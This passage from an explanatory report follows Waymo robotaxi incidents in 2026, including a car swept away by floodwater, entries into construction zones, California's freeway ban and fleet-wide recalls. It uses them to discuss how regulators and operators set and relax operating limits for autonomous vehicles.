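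The company also stated that its updated software would have kept the car stationary on 2 October. That is credible for this collision, because engineers can replay the recorded data. But it is little evidence of how the software would respond to a collision it misjudges in a different way, or of whether an uncertainty signal would have detected the error.

### Floods, roadworks and narrower limits

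On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph limit. It detected water that might be impassable and continued at a lower speed, according to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The flood swept the car away (The Washington Times, 2026). Although the perception system had detected the danger, slowing down was an unsuitable response, because it helps when a car needs more time or distance to stop but does little to make deep water passable.

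Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles and, as an interim remedy, used weather-related controls and map changes to keep them off faster roads when and where flooding was more likely. Such limits work even if a car misjudges the water in front of it, but they also rule out trips on roads that turn out to be dry. In May, Waymo suspended all service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas because of extreme weather, according to SFist (2026). The next day it withdrew from freeways in four other areas because of problems with construction zones.

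Waymo reported 13 such incidents in April and May, according to Curry's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall* (2026). Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives two possible reasons why a car might drive into a construction zone at speed. The car may fail to recognise the zone, which could be a silent error, or it may put too much priority on avoiding another hazard, which better uncertainty estimates might not fix.

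Waymo later returned to freeways, and the problem recurred. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. Another car tried to pass police vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) reports that California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November, and that the company then stopped using freeways in every market. At the end of the month, Waymo issued two recalls covering all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). One concerned closed freeway lanes, and the other concerned cars that did not stay stopped when police signalled by hand.

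In these cases, people tightened the limits after an incident, and the change applied to whole cities or road types. This is much slower than an onboard adaptive envelope, but it doesn't depend on the car detecting its own error. The return to freeways also shows that relaxing a limit requires evidence that the original problem is gone, just as the drone's enlarged safe set had to be checked in flight.

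New state rules give the DMV explicit power to restrict the size of a company's fleet and where, how fast and in what weather it operates, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. Companies must also report system failures, hard braking, immobilised vehicles and miles travelled. Dividing the number of immobilisations by miles travelled would show how often cars get stuck, but separating necessary stops from unnecessary ones would also require knowing why each car stopped.
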